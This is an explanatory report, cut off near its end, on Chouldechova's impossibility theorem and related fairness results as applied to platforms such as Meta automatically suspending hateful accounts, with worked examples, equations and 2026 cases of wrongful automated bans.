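# Chouldechova's impossibility theorem and the choice of fairness criterion when platforms automatically suspend hateful accounts

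## How does software come to suspend an account for hate, and what kinds of error can it make?

In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova published an impossibility theorem about methods that sort people into two classes, such as likely and unlikely reoffenders. If the trait being predicted is more common in one social group than in another, any method that makes mistakes will have unequal results for the groups on at least one of three common measures of error. Chouldechova was writing about criminal courts, but the theorem also applies to software that picks out social media accounts to suspend for hate. A platform that wants to be fair to different groups of users therefore has to choose which measure to put first.

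Suspension here means removing a user's access to an account, temporarily or permanently, rather than deleting individual posts. A hateful account is one that breaks the platform's hate rules badly or often enough that those rules call for suspension. Most examples below come from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which publishes its suspension rules in some detail.

### Two routes to suspension

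People may already have read a post by the time it is deleted, and the user is still free to write another. The Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's moderation, considered one such user in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). He ran an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, and within a year he had broken Meta's rules on hateful conduct, harassment, nudity and several other subjects. Meta deleted posts, including one that aimed an anti-gay slur at politicians, and barred the account from live broadcasting ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the violations continued. In 2025 Meta permanently disabled the account after finding two posts that showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and the Board agreed with that decision.

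Suspending an account also harms the user far more than deleting a post does. The Board received more than 750 valid comments on the case, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts and either did not know why or thought the reason was wrong. Many had lost touch with friends, followers or business contacts.

An account that posts hate is usually suspended after a series of strikes. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, Meta removes a post that breaks its rules and may also record a strike against the account, depending on the post's severity, context and age. For most violations, Meta counts no strike if the post is more than 90 days old (four years for more severe violations), and all strikes expire after a year. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike brings a warning, and the second to sixth bring limits on particular features, such as posting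 in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting for a day, and from the tenth onwards the ban lasts 30 days. A user who keeps breaking the rules after that loses the account.

It is unclear how many strikes this takes. Meta's *Disabling accounts* puts both the 30-day restrictions and possible removal at five strikes, and the Board pointed out that this does not fit the sequence of penalties just described. Meta told the Board that it disables accounts once they reach a set threshold of standard strikes or a separate threshold of severe ones. Instagram has fewer steps before an account is disabled. Meta does not temporarily suspend accounts there for breaking its rules, and only bars them from live broadcasts before disabling them.

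Meta announced in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) that it was raising the number of strikes that lead to a penalty on Facebook, citing proportionality. Gizmodo quoted Monika Bickert, Meta's vice president of content policy, giving another reason: "we know we don't always get it right."

Meta can also disable an account before it reaches the strike limit, by judging the account as a whole. One violation is enough if it is sufficiently severe, such as posting child sexual exploitation or threatening someone's life. When users report an account, Meta reviews its profile picture, name, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. It disables some accounts because of who holds them, including those of people it classes as dangerous. It may also act on indirect signals, such as liking or saving violating content, or belonging to a group that Meta removed for severe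 violations. Meta does not include ordinary hate speech in its examples of violations that end an account at once. An account full of slurs would therefore normally have to reach the strike limit before Meta disabled it, unless someone reported it and Meta decided to disable it after reviewing the whole account.

Strikes give some protection against a single mistake, since one wrongly deleted post usually brings no more than a warning. But they can also magnify small differences in error rates between users. Suppose a user writes 3,000 posts and comments in a year, none of them hateful, and the software wrongly removes one in 1,000. If every removal brings a strike and the mistakes are independent, the user can expect three false strikes, and the chance of ten or more is about 0.1%. If a second innocent user posts as often but has a vocabulary or subject matter that triples the error rate,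 that user can expect nine false strikes, and the chance of ten or more is about 41%. The error rates are invented, and successful appeals would lower both results, because Meta cancels a strike when it reverses a removal. Still, a platform that compares groups only by its error rate per post could overlook a much larger difference in suspensions.

### How much of this Meta had automated by late 2026

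Meta has used software to find abusive posts for years, and has paid people at outside firms such as Accenture to review them. In 2025 it began focusing its own searches on illegal and high-severity content and relying more on user reports for everything else, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

The larger change came the following year, when Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. These systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta committed to switching only where the new systems had consistently done better than its existing methods. People would still make the final ruling on appeals against disabled accounts, according to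 Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

By June, Meta had replaced human reviewers with language models for about half of review requests, and it was aiming for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) takes these figures from the Financial Times. Meta told the newspaper that the models find 10% more violations than human reviewers and make 13% fewer mistakes. Some Meta employees warned that the company was moving too quickly and with too little oversight.

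The two percentages are relative figures, so nobody can convert them into a number of wrongful decisions without knowing the human reviewers' own error rate. They were also reported without a breakdown by type of violation or by group of users, so they don't show how well the models perform on hate. The successes that Meta described in March concerned scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation.

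More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers, lost her accounts over alleged fraud, and Meta rejected her appeal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. If so, the new language models did not cause those bans, but automated tools still did.

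Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* on the suspension of queer and migrant projects in Germany. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast on queer and migrant subjects and of a service that lends equipment to queer and trans artists. Meta had taken down the Facebook account linked to both, for reasons he could not discover. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals and got no answer.

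In the best-known case of 2026, which did not involve a hate classifier, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. The suspension lasted about 90 minutes on 17 October, at the height of a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that the company's network security systems had reacted to a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which was reading profiles and posts. The tool read about four times as fast as a human user, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026), and Meta apologised. Ten days later, an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, used to reach Latino voters in Florida went down during a rally and was back by the next morning.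 *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that the notice she received cited Meta's rules on "account integrity".

Meta did not publicly give hate as the reason in any of these cases. They are good evidence that automated suspension goes wrong and that users can struggle to reach a person who will correct the mistake, but poor evidence of how often a hate classifier errs, or against whom. Journalists hear about the suspensions that someone disputes and have no count of the rest. Estimating an error rate requires a judgement on every account in a population.

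### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. To build one for hateful accounts, developers usually have human annotators judge whether each account in a sample is hateful and record that judgement as a label. The program finds patterns that go with the labels and uses them to give any new account a score, which in the simplest case is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the account is hateful. The platform then sets a threshold and flags, or marks for suspension, any account whose score is above it. The strike system works the same way, with the number of strikes as a crude score and the strike limit as the threshold.

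Where the threshold should lie depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The textbook chapter *Classification* sets out the standard result that, if wrongly suspending a user and missing a hateful account are equally bad and the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that minimises error is 1/2. If wrongful suspension is worse, the threshold should be higher. Let *s* be the harm of a wrongful suspension, *m* the harm of a miss and *p* the probability that the account is hateful. Leaving the account alone has an expected harm of *p* × *m*, and suspending it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *s*, so suspension does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *s*/(*s* + *m*). A platform that considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a miss should suspend an account only when *p* is above 0.9.

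Any threshold produces four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented set of 1,000 accounts, 40 of them hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Not hateful | 24 (false positives) | 936 (true negatives) | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Four quantities follow from it:

- The **base rate** is the share of all accounts that are hateful: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
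- The **false positive rate** is the share of non-hateful accounts that the classifier flags: 24 of 960, or 2.5%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of hateful accounts that it fails to flag: 4 of 40, or 10%.
- **Precision**, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged accounts that are hateful: 36 of 60, or 60%.

Overall accuracy, the share of accounts that the classifier gets right, is less useful. It is 97.2% here, but a program that never flagged any account would score 96%.

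Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the platform raises it so that the classifier flags only 30 accounts, 24 of them hateful and 6 not. The false positive rate falls to about 0.6% and precision rises to 80%. But the classifier now misses 16 of the 40 hateful accounts, which raises the false negative rate from 10% to 40%. Missed accounts can also harm people. In the case before the Oversight Board, Meta failed for a long time to act on the threats against the journalist, and acted only after she complained to people she knew at the company.

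All these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct, but labels can be wrong. To estimate the precision of its removals, Meta has people re-examine a sample of removed content and label each item as violating or not. Meta acknowledges in *Precision* that these people sometimes make mistakes, so it may have two of them review an item and a third settle any disagreement. This sample contains only content that Meta acted on, so it gives no information about violations that Meta missed. To estimate the false negative rate, someone also has to check accounts or posts that the software left alone.

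### Two questions about the same mistakes

The false positive rate and precision both depend on the 24 wrongly flagged accounts in the table, but they divide by different totals. The false positive rate is the chance that a user who has broken no rule will be suspended, which here is 2.5%, or one in 40. Precision is the chance that the holder of a suspended account did break the rules, which here is 60%, so two in five suspended users are innocent.

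Meta's published figures contain a real example, though for posts and other content rather than accounts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content users produced on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. It also reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both statements can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. A false positive rate would divide by only the content that breaks no rule, whereas Meta divides by all content, but the difference is negligible when violations are rare. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures do not carry over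 to suspended accounts, because a suspension may rest on many removals or on a separate judgement of the whole account.

Meta also estimates the number of items it wrongly removes, which it calls false positive volume. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled this number in late 2025. A count is the right measure of the total harm mistakes do, but it is a bad way to compare groups of different sizes, since a larger group will tend to suffer more mistakes even if the software treats everyone alike.

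Comparing groups requires a separate version of the table for each. The groups can be author groups, meaning the social groups of the account holders, or target groups, meaning those that the hate attacks. The distinction matters because a wrongful suspension harms the author, while a miss mainly harms the target. There are several possible fairness criteria. Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires that the same proportion of flagged accounts be hateful in every group. Equal false positive rates, or predictive equality, requires that innocent users in every group run the same risk of suspension. Equal error rates, also called error rate balance or equalized odds, also requires that the false negative rates be the same. Chouldechova's theorem uses three measures, which are precision and the two error rates.

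Calibration is a criterion for the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. It holds when accounts with the same score are equally likely to be hateful whatever their group. For example, if 70% of the accounts that score 0.7 in one group are hateful, then 70% of those that score 0.7 in the other group are too. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that each score matches the actual share of hateful accounts in both groups, and that the threshold is 0.6. If nearly all the flagged accounts in one group score about 0.9 and nearly all those in the other score about 0.65, precision will be close to 90% in the first group and 65% in the second.

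## What exactly did Chouldechova prove, and what does it leave possible?

Chouldechova's theorem came out of an argument about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, but only 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

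Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, later renamed itself equivant. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that ProPublica had used statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates. Northpointe looked at precision instead, and COMPAS did well on that measure, because defendants it rated as high risk were about equally likely to reoffend in both racial groups. ProPublica replied that a score might be unbiased from the judge's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

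Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sets of figures could be right, and that these base rates made the conflict between them unavoidable. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants, 3,696 black and 2,454 white. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its precision was about equal for the two groups at any cutoff of 4 or more, but its error rates differed at every cutoff. A large gap in error rates remained when Chouldechova raised the cutoff for "high risk" to 7. Some critics had complained that ProPublica's cutoff, which counted scores above 4 as high risk, was too low.

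The recidivism figures are unreliable for two reasons. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica had built its data set incorrectly, which raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts precision, but has little effect on the two error rates. Chouldechova pointed out that police never solve most property crimes and about half of violent ones, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did. Neither flaw undermines the theorem, because it concerns how the recorded figures are related to one another. Similarly, a platform may have wrong labels, but the base rate, precision and error rates it calculates from them will still obey the equation below.

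### One equation for all four outcomes

A group of *N* accounts, of which a share *p* are hateful, contains *pN* hateful accounts and (1 − *p*)*N* others. A classifier with false negative rate FNR flags a share 1 − FNR of the hateful accounts, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives.

Precision, or PPV for positive predictive value, fixes how many false positives come with them. At a precision of 60%, there are two false positives for every three true positives. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true one. Multiplying this by the number of true positives gives the total number of false positives. Dividing the total by the number of non-hateful accounts, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate, FPR. The *N* cancels, leaving

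FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The earlier table of 1,000 invented accounts can serve as a check. Its base rate was 4%, its precision 60% and its false negative rate 10%. These give a false positive rate of 0.04/0.96 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.025, or 2.5%, which matches the table.

Suppose that a classifier has the same precision and the same false negative rate in two groups. The second and third factors on the right are then equal, so only *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that an account in the group is hateful, can differ. If the base rates differ, these odds differ, and so must the false positive rates. By the same reasoning, if any two of the three measures are equal across the groups but the base rates are not, the third measure must differ.

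In the COMPAS data, the odds of reoffending were about 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, black defendants who did not reoffend would therefore have been about 1.6 times as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The actual ratio was about 1.9, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72%) than of white reoffenders (52%).

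The equation holds whether the classifier is a language model, a count of strikes or a team of human reviewers. It also holds when the comparison is limited to similar cases. Chouldechova found that the gap between black and white defendants was smaller but still present after she accounted for differences in their histories. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black people as for white people. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, they were 1.72 times as high. If a platform compared only accounts of the same age, or with the same number of posts, the equation would still apply within each of those classes, with the groups' base rates for that class.

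### What a platform can give up

Since one of the three measures has to differ, the designer of a classifier can choose which. Chouldechova went through the options.

If precision and false positive rates are kept equal, false negative rates must be unequal. Chouldechova calculated that on the COMPAS data, with precision fixed at the white defendants' 59%, lowering the black defendants' false positive rate to the white level would raise their false negative rate from 0.28 to around 0.7. The program would then miss about seven in ten of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. This follows from the equation because, when precision is fixed, false positives and true positives rise and fall together, so the program can only flag fewer people who would not reoffend by also flagging fewer who would. On a platform, a similar result would leave most hateful accounts in the group with the higher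 base rate online.

If a designer keeps precision and false negative rates equal across groups, false positive rates will be unequal, and innocent users in the group with more hateful accounts will be more likely to be suspended. The alternative is to keep precision and false positive rates equal and accept unequal false negative rates. Chouldechova thought both options might generally be undesirable, because each reduces the disparity between groups among one set of people (those who reoffend or those who don't) and may increase it among the other.

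The remaining option is to let precision differ and make both error rates equal, which Chouldechova suggested may be best in at least some cases. The difference in precision need not be large. If black defendants in Broward County had had the same two error rates as white defendants, the equation puts precision at about 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova also found that letting precision vary by even five percentage points allowed a wide range of error rates. Error rates can be made equal by using a score that does not have equal precision to begin with, or by setting a different threshold for each group. The theorem doesn't establish that any of the three options is best. Her preference rested partly on a calculation of how unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties, and a platform with other priorities could reasonably choose differently.

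### When all three can be equal

The obvious exception is equal base rates. If hateful accounts are equally common in both groups, the odds in the equation are the same, so all three measures can be equal across the groups. The measures may still differ because the classifier works less well on one group's language, but better data or a better model might remove that gap.

The other exception is a classifier that never flags an innocent account. It is usually described as perfect prediction, which is slightly too narrow. If the base rates differ and all three measures are equal across the groups, the product of the last two factors in the equation must be zero, which happens when precision is 100%. Suppose a classifier flags no innocent accounts but misses 40% of the hateful ones in each group. Then precision is 100%, the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 40% in both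 groups, whatever the base rates. So when base rates differ, a classifier that produces some false positives must treat the groups unequally on at least one of the three measures, but a classifier whose only mistakes are false negatives need not. If an unflagged account must also be equally likely to be harmless in both groups, perfect prediction is the only exception left.

The loophole is of little practical use to a large platform. Meta estimates that about one in ten of its content removals is a mistake, and a threshold high enough to rule out every false positive would probably leave most hateful accounts active.

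The product is also zero when the false negative rate is 100%, as it is for some useless classifiers. A classifier that flags nobody has equal error rates across groups, but its precision is undefined because there are no flagged accounts. One that flags only innocent accounts, at the same rate in each group, has a precision of zero in both. The theorem still applies to suspending accounts at random. A coin toss gives every group the same error rates, but the share of hateful accounts among those suspended is the group's base rate, so precision differs.

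### The theorem about calibration is a different one

Chouldechova's theorem concerns equal precision among accounts above a threshold. People often summarise it as showing that a score cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates when base rates differ, but she did not prove that, and in its plain sense it is false. She noted that a well-calibrated score can fail to have equal precision. Calibration and equal precision coincide when the score takes only two values and both groups share them.

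There is an impossibility theorem about calibration, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved it, and it does not mention thresholds. They set three conditions, which for hateful accounts are as follows:

- Among the accounts in each group that receive a given score, the share that are hateful equals that score. (This is calibration in a strict form, where the score has to be the true frequency and not merely mean the same thing in both groups.)
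- The average score of hateful accounts is the same in both groups.
- The average score of non-hateful accounts is the same in both groups.

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that no score can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof takes only a few lines. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of hateful accounts in it. Ten accounts that score 0.7, for example, add 7 to the total, and seven of them are hateful. The average score in the group is therefore its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of the non-hateful accounts and *y* that of the hateful ones. Weighting each by its share of the group gives

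(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and so *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

This closely resembles Chouldechova's equation, with the average score of innocent accounts in place of the false positive rate and the odds in the same position. If one group has a base rate of 20% and the other of 50%, then *x* has to equal both 0.25 × (1 − *y*) and 1 − *y*. The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so every hateful account must score 1 and every other account 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. The simplest gives every account the base rate as its score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless because it doesn't distinguish hateful accounts from innocent ones.

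Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem applies to human judgement as well as software, and to scores that use the account holder's group.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "equalized odds." Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, point out that authors use it for at least three different conditions and that impossibility theorems are sometimes misreported as a result. It can mean that both groups have the same average score among people with the trait, and the same average score among people without it, as in the Kleinberg theorem. It can mean that both groups have the same error rates at a chosen threshold, which is how this report uses it. Or it can mean that both groups have the same full distribution of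 scores among people with the trait, and likewise among people without it. A score that meets the third condition also meets the first two, but neither of those guarantees the other. The threshold condition is the relevant one for a platform that suspends accounts, because a user whose score falls below the threshold keeps the account whether the score was 0.1 or 0.4.

### A calibrated score with equal error rates

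An invented example shows that calibration and equal error rates can hold at the same time. Groups A and B have 1,000 accounts each, and hate is much more common in B. Each group's accounts receive one of two scores, and the platform suspends every account that scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful accounts | 200 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Accounts with the higher score | 200 score 0.60 (120 hateful) | 350 score 0.857 (300 hateful) |
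| Accounts with the lower score | 800 score 0.10 (80 hateful) | 650 score 0.308 (200 hateful) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800, or 10% | 50 of 500, or 10% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200, or 40% | 200 of 500, or 40% |
| Precision | 120 of 200, or 60% | 300 of 350, or 86% |
| Average score, hateful accounts | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Average score, other accounts | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The score is calibrated, since 120 of 200 is 0.60, 300 of 350 is 0.857, and so on. One threshold for everyone gives both groups the same two error rates, and an innocent user has a one in ten chance of suspension in either group. As Chouldechova's theorem requires, precision still differs. It is 60% in A and 86% in B, so two in five suspended users in A are innocent, compared with one in seven in B. The Kleinberg theorem requires the groups' average scores to differ, and they are far apart, but those averages don't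 affect who loses an account.

The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* works through a similar case and warns that unadjusted scores will seldom give both groups exactly the same error rates. As a platform moves its threshold, the share of hateful accounts it flags and the share of innocent ones it flags change together. An ROC curve plots one share against the other, showing every combination the score can produce. For the two error rates to be equal across groups, both groups have to be at the same point on this graph, so their curves must at least touch there, which would take luck or deliberate design.

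The example was constructed so that no score occurs in both groups, which means anyone who saw an account's score could tell which group the account belonged to. To produce such scores, a platform would need to know or infer the account holder's group.

### When such scores exist

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out exactly when a designer can do this. Suppose the platform flags accounts that score at or above a cutoff *t*. If the score is calibrated, each flagged account has a probability of at least *t* of being hateful, so precision must be at least *t* in each group. Each unflagged account has a probability below *t*, so more than 1 − *t* of the unflagged accounts in each group must be harmless.

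These requirements are also sufficient. For any classifier that meets them, we can build a calibrated score by assigning each flagged account its group's precision, and each unflagged account the share of its group's unflagged accounts that are hateful. The scores in the table follow this method. So the question is whether a classifier can achieve the same pair of error rates in both groups while keeping precision high enough in both.

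The answer depends heavily on the cutoff. At 0.5 the example passes, with precision of 60% and 86%. But a platform that considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a miss would suspend only above 0.9, so precision would have to reach 90% in both groups. In group A, where the odds are one to four, the classifier would have to flag hateful accounts at 36 times the rate at which it flags innocent ones, compared with six times in the example. Reich and Vijaykumar note that as false positives become very costly relative to misses, the possible solutions shrink towards flagging nobody. A cautious platform would therefore find a solution harder to reach, especially if hateful accounts are rarer than one in five. More informative data make solutions easier to find, because they let the classifier better separate hateful accounts from innocent ones.

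COMPAS passes the test. Reich and Vijaykumar took the Broward County scores, converted them into probabilities and used a cutoff of 0.54, the lowest score that counted as high risk in ProPublica's analysis. Their method finds the equal error rates that do the least harm, then adjusts the scores as little as possible to produce them, moving some people's scores at random. It removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. The original scores had about equal precision for the two groups, but by Chouldechova's theorem the adjusted ones could not.

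They also measured what such an adjustment costs, in a simulation of lending based on a US household survey. Without any correction, a lender would have approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Equalising this rate, which equalises only one of the two error rates, brought it to 72.7% for both groups and increased the lender's losses by about 3%. Also keeping the scores calibrated did not increase losses further. Leaving sensitive information out of the model, as many firms do, lowered the approval rates to a still unequal 60.3% and 51.8%, and made losses 14% higher than with no correction. Most loan applicants are good risks, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to what would happen with hateful accounts. Still, the last result is a reason to doubt that a platform can make its classifier fair simply by hiding group membership from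 it.

### Calibration with one error constraint

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On Fairness and Calibration* in 2017. They found that it is sometimes possible to keep calibration and equalise one kind of error, but that equalising a second kind as well requires perfect prediction. Even equalising one kind means making predictions worse for the group that has the better ones, since the other group's predictions can't be improved without better data. The best way to do this while staying calibrated is to pick some members of the better-predicted group at random and replace their scores with the group's base rate. On a platform, an openly hateful account might then escape suspension because its score happened to be replaced. Pleiss and colleagues expected most practitioners to object to this.

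They tried the method on three data sets. It had little downside when predicting which adults had heart disease. When predicting incomes, they could equalise one kind of error between men and women, but the gap in the other kind grew. The method failed altogether on COMPAS, because matching the false positive rates would have required a score for one group that was worse than giving everyone in it the base rate.

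Reich and Vijaykumar equalised both error rates on COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. This doesn't contradict the result of Pleiss and colleagues, because the two papers measure errors differently. Pleiss and colleagues use average scores, as Kleinberg did, while Reich and Vijaykumar count who ends up above the cutoff. The two measures also give different results in the invented example above. The average score of innocent accounts is 0.15 in group A and 0.36 in group B. Making A's scores less informative could raise its average to at most 0.20, by giving everyone in A that score. For hateful accounts, making B's scores less informative could lower its average only to 0.50, while A's is 0.40. Neither average can be equalised this way, yet the suspensions have exactly equal error rates.

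The appropriate measure depends on how the score is used. A judge may see a defendant's score and be influenced by every point, so average scores matter in court. They would also matter on a platform that used scores to reduce the reach of posts by degrees. When a platform suspends accounts, users are affected by how many accounts score above the threshold, so the pessimistic result matters less.

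### Weaker criteria and longer lists

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to avoid the Kleinberg theorem by requiring something weaker than calibration. One proposal, base rate tracking, requires only that the average score differ from the base rate by the same amount in every group. A score that averaged 0.30 in group A and 0.60 in group B would pass, because it would overestimate hate by ten percentage points in both. Calibrated scores always pass, because their average equals the base rate in each group.

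Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that base rate tracking is just as incompatible with equal average scores for hateful and for innocent accounts. In the notation used above, the average score minus the base rate is *x* − *p*(*x* + 1 − *y*). If this difference, *x* and *y* are all the same in both groups, then either *p* is the same too or *x* + 1 − *y* is zero, which again means perfect prediction. Comparing ratios instead of differences leads to the same result. Like the original theorem, however, this one concerns average scores, and equal error rates at a threshold remain possible.

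Nielsen and Stewart found a weaker criterion that is compatible with equal error rates in all three senses. They call it spanning, and it requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. It rules out a score that rates every member of a group as more dangerous than the group's average member is. But a score passes if it gives one account in each group a 0 and another a 1, whatever it gives the rest. Nielsen and Stewart accept that the criterion is weak and don't offer it as sufficient for fairness. It seems too weak for a platform to learn much from it.

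Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that passing a finite list of criteria, however long, cannot certify that a model is fair. They represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion checks whether the arrow has any length in one direction. The arrow may still have length in a direction that wasn't checked, so whenever the groups' data differ at all, the model fails some further criterion. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

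The result depends on a very demanding standard of fairness. Two groups of users who write about different subjects have different data, so they will differ on some criterion, but that difference need not wrong anybody. Matsui Smola and Smola also acknowledge that a limited class of criteria, such as all those built from a fixed set of features, can be fully checked with a finite list. A platform that has decided which inequalities matter can therefore still test for them.

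Their paper also covers the demand that the classifier flag the same share of each group, which Chouldechova set aside as hard to justify in criminal justice. Critics of a platform may well ask for this, since suspension counts are easier to obtain than error rates. When base rates differ, no useful classifier can meet this demand and also have equal error rates across groups. In the example, the classifier flags 20% of group A and 35% of group B. This 15-point gap is the 30-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.5, the difference between the share of hateful accounts flagged (60%) and the share of innocent ones flagged (10%). If the error rates stay equal and the base rates stay different, the gap closes only when the classifier flags hateful and innocent accounts at the same rate.

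## How large is the conflict when hateful accounts are rare?

Chouldechova's theorem shows that unequal base rates force some inequality between groups, but not how much. Hate is much rarer than reoffending was in her COMPAS data. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

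These are shares of posts, and the share of accounts that are hateful may be quite different. It will be lower if a few prolific users write most of the hate. It could be higher if many users each write a little, though a single hateful tweet would not normally justify suspension. Base rates of 1% and 2% are therefore a guess, but they are probably closer to a platform's real rates than the 39% and 51% in the COMPAS data.

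### An example with base rates of 1% and 2%

Suppose that two groups have a million accounts each, and that 1% of the accounts in one group and 2% in the other are hateful. Suppose also that a classifier has a precision of 90% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups.

In the 1% group, the classifier flags 6,000 of the 10,000 hateful accounts. One flagged account in ten is innocent, so it also flags about 667 innocent accounts. In the 2% group, it flags 12,000 of the 20,000 hateful accounts and about 1,333 innocent ones. The false positive rates, 0.067% and 0.136%, differ by only 0.07 percentage points, but an innocent user in the 2% group is about twice as likely to lose an account (about 1 in 735, compared with 1 in 1,485).

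A platform that objects to this can make a different measure unequal instead. The table shows the results for the 2% group under each choice, with the results for the 1% group held fixed.

| | 1% group | 2% group: equal precision and false negative rates | 2% group: equal precision and false positive rates | 2% group: equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful accounts flagged | 6,000 | 12,000 | 5,939 | 12,000 |
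| Hateful accounts missed | 4,000 | 8,000 | 14,061 | 8,000 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 667 | 1,333 | 660 | 660 |
| False positive rate | 0.067% | 0.136% | 0.067% | 0.067% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Lowering the 2% group's false positive rate to match the 1% group's, while holding precision at 90%, spares 673 innocent users but leaves 6,061 more hateful accounts active, nine for every innocent user spared. The platform can't avoid this by raising the 1% group's rate to 0.136% instead. At the same precision, the classifier would have to flag more than 12,000 hateful accounts in that group, which has only 10,000.

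If the two groups have equal error rates instead, precision is lower for the group with fewer hateful accounts. One in ten suspended users is innocent in the group where 1% of accounts are hateful, compared with one in 19 in the group where 2% are.

### Why the factor of two keeps coming back

The odds that an account is hateful are 1 to 99 in one group and 2 to 98 in the other, which is 2.02 times as high. Every choice in the table leaves a difference of this same ratio between the groups. When precision and false negative rates are equal, the false positive rates differ by a factor of 2.02. When precision and false positive rates are equal, the classifier catches 60% of hateful accounts in one group and 29.7% in the other. When the error rates are equal, the odds that a flagged account is hateful are 9 to 1 in the 1% group and about 18.2 to 1 in the 2% group.

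This follows from writing out Chouldechova's equation for each group and dividing one by the other:

ratio of base-rate odds = (ratio of false positive rates × ratio of precision odds) ÷ ratio of the shares of hateful accounts flagged

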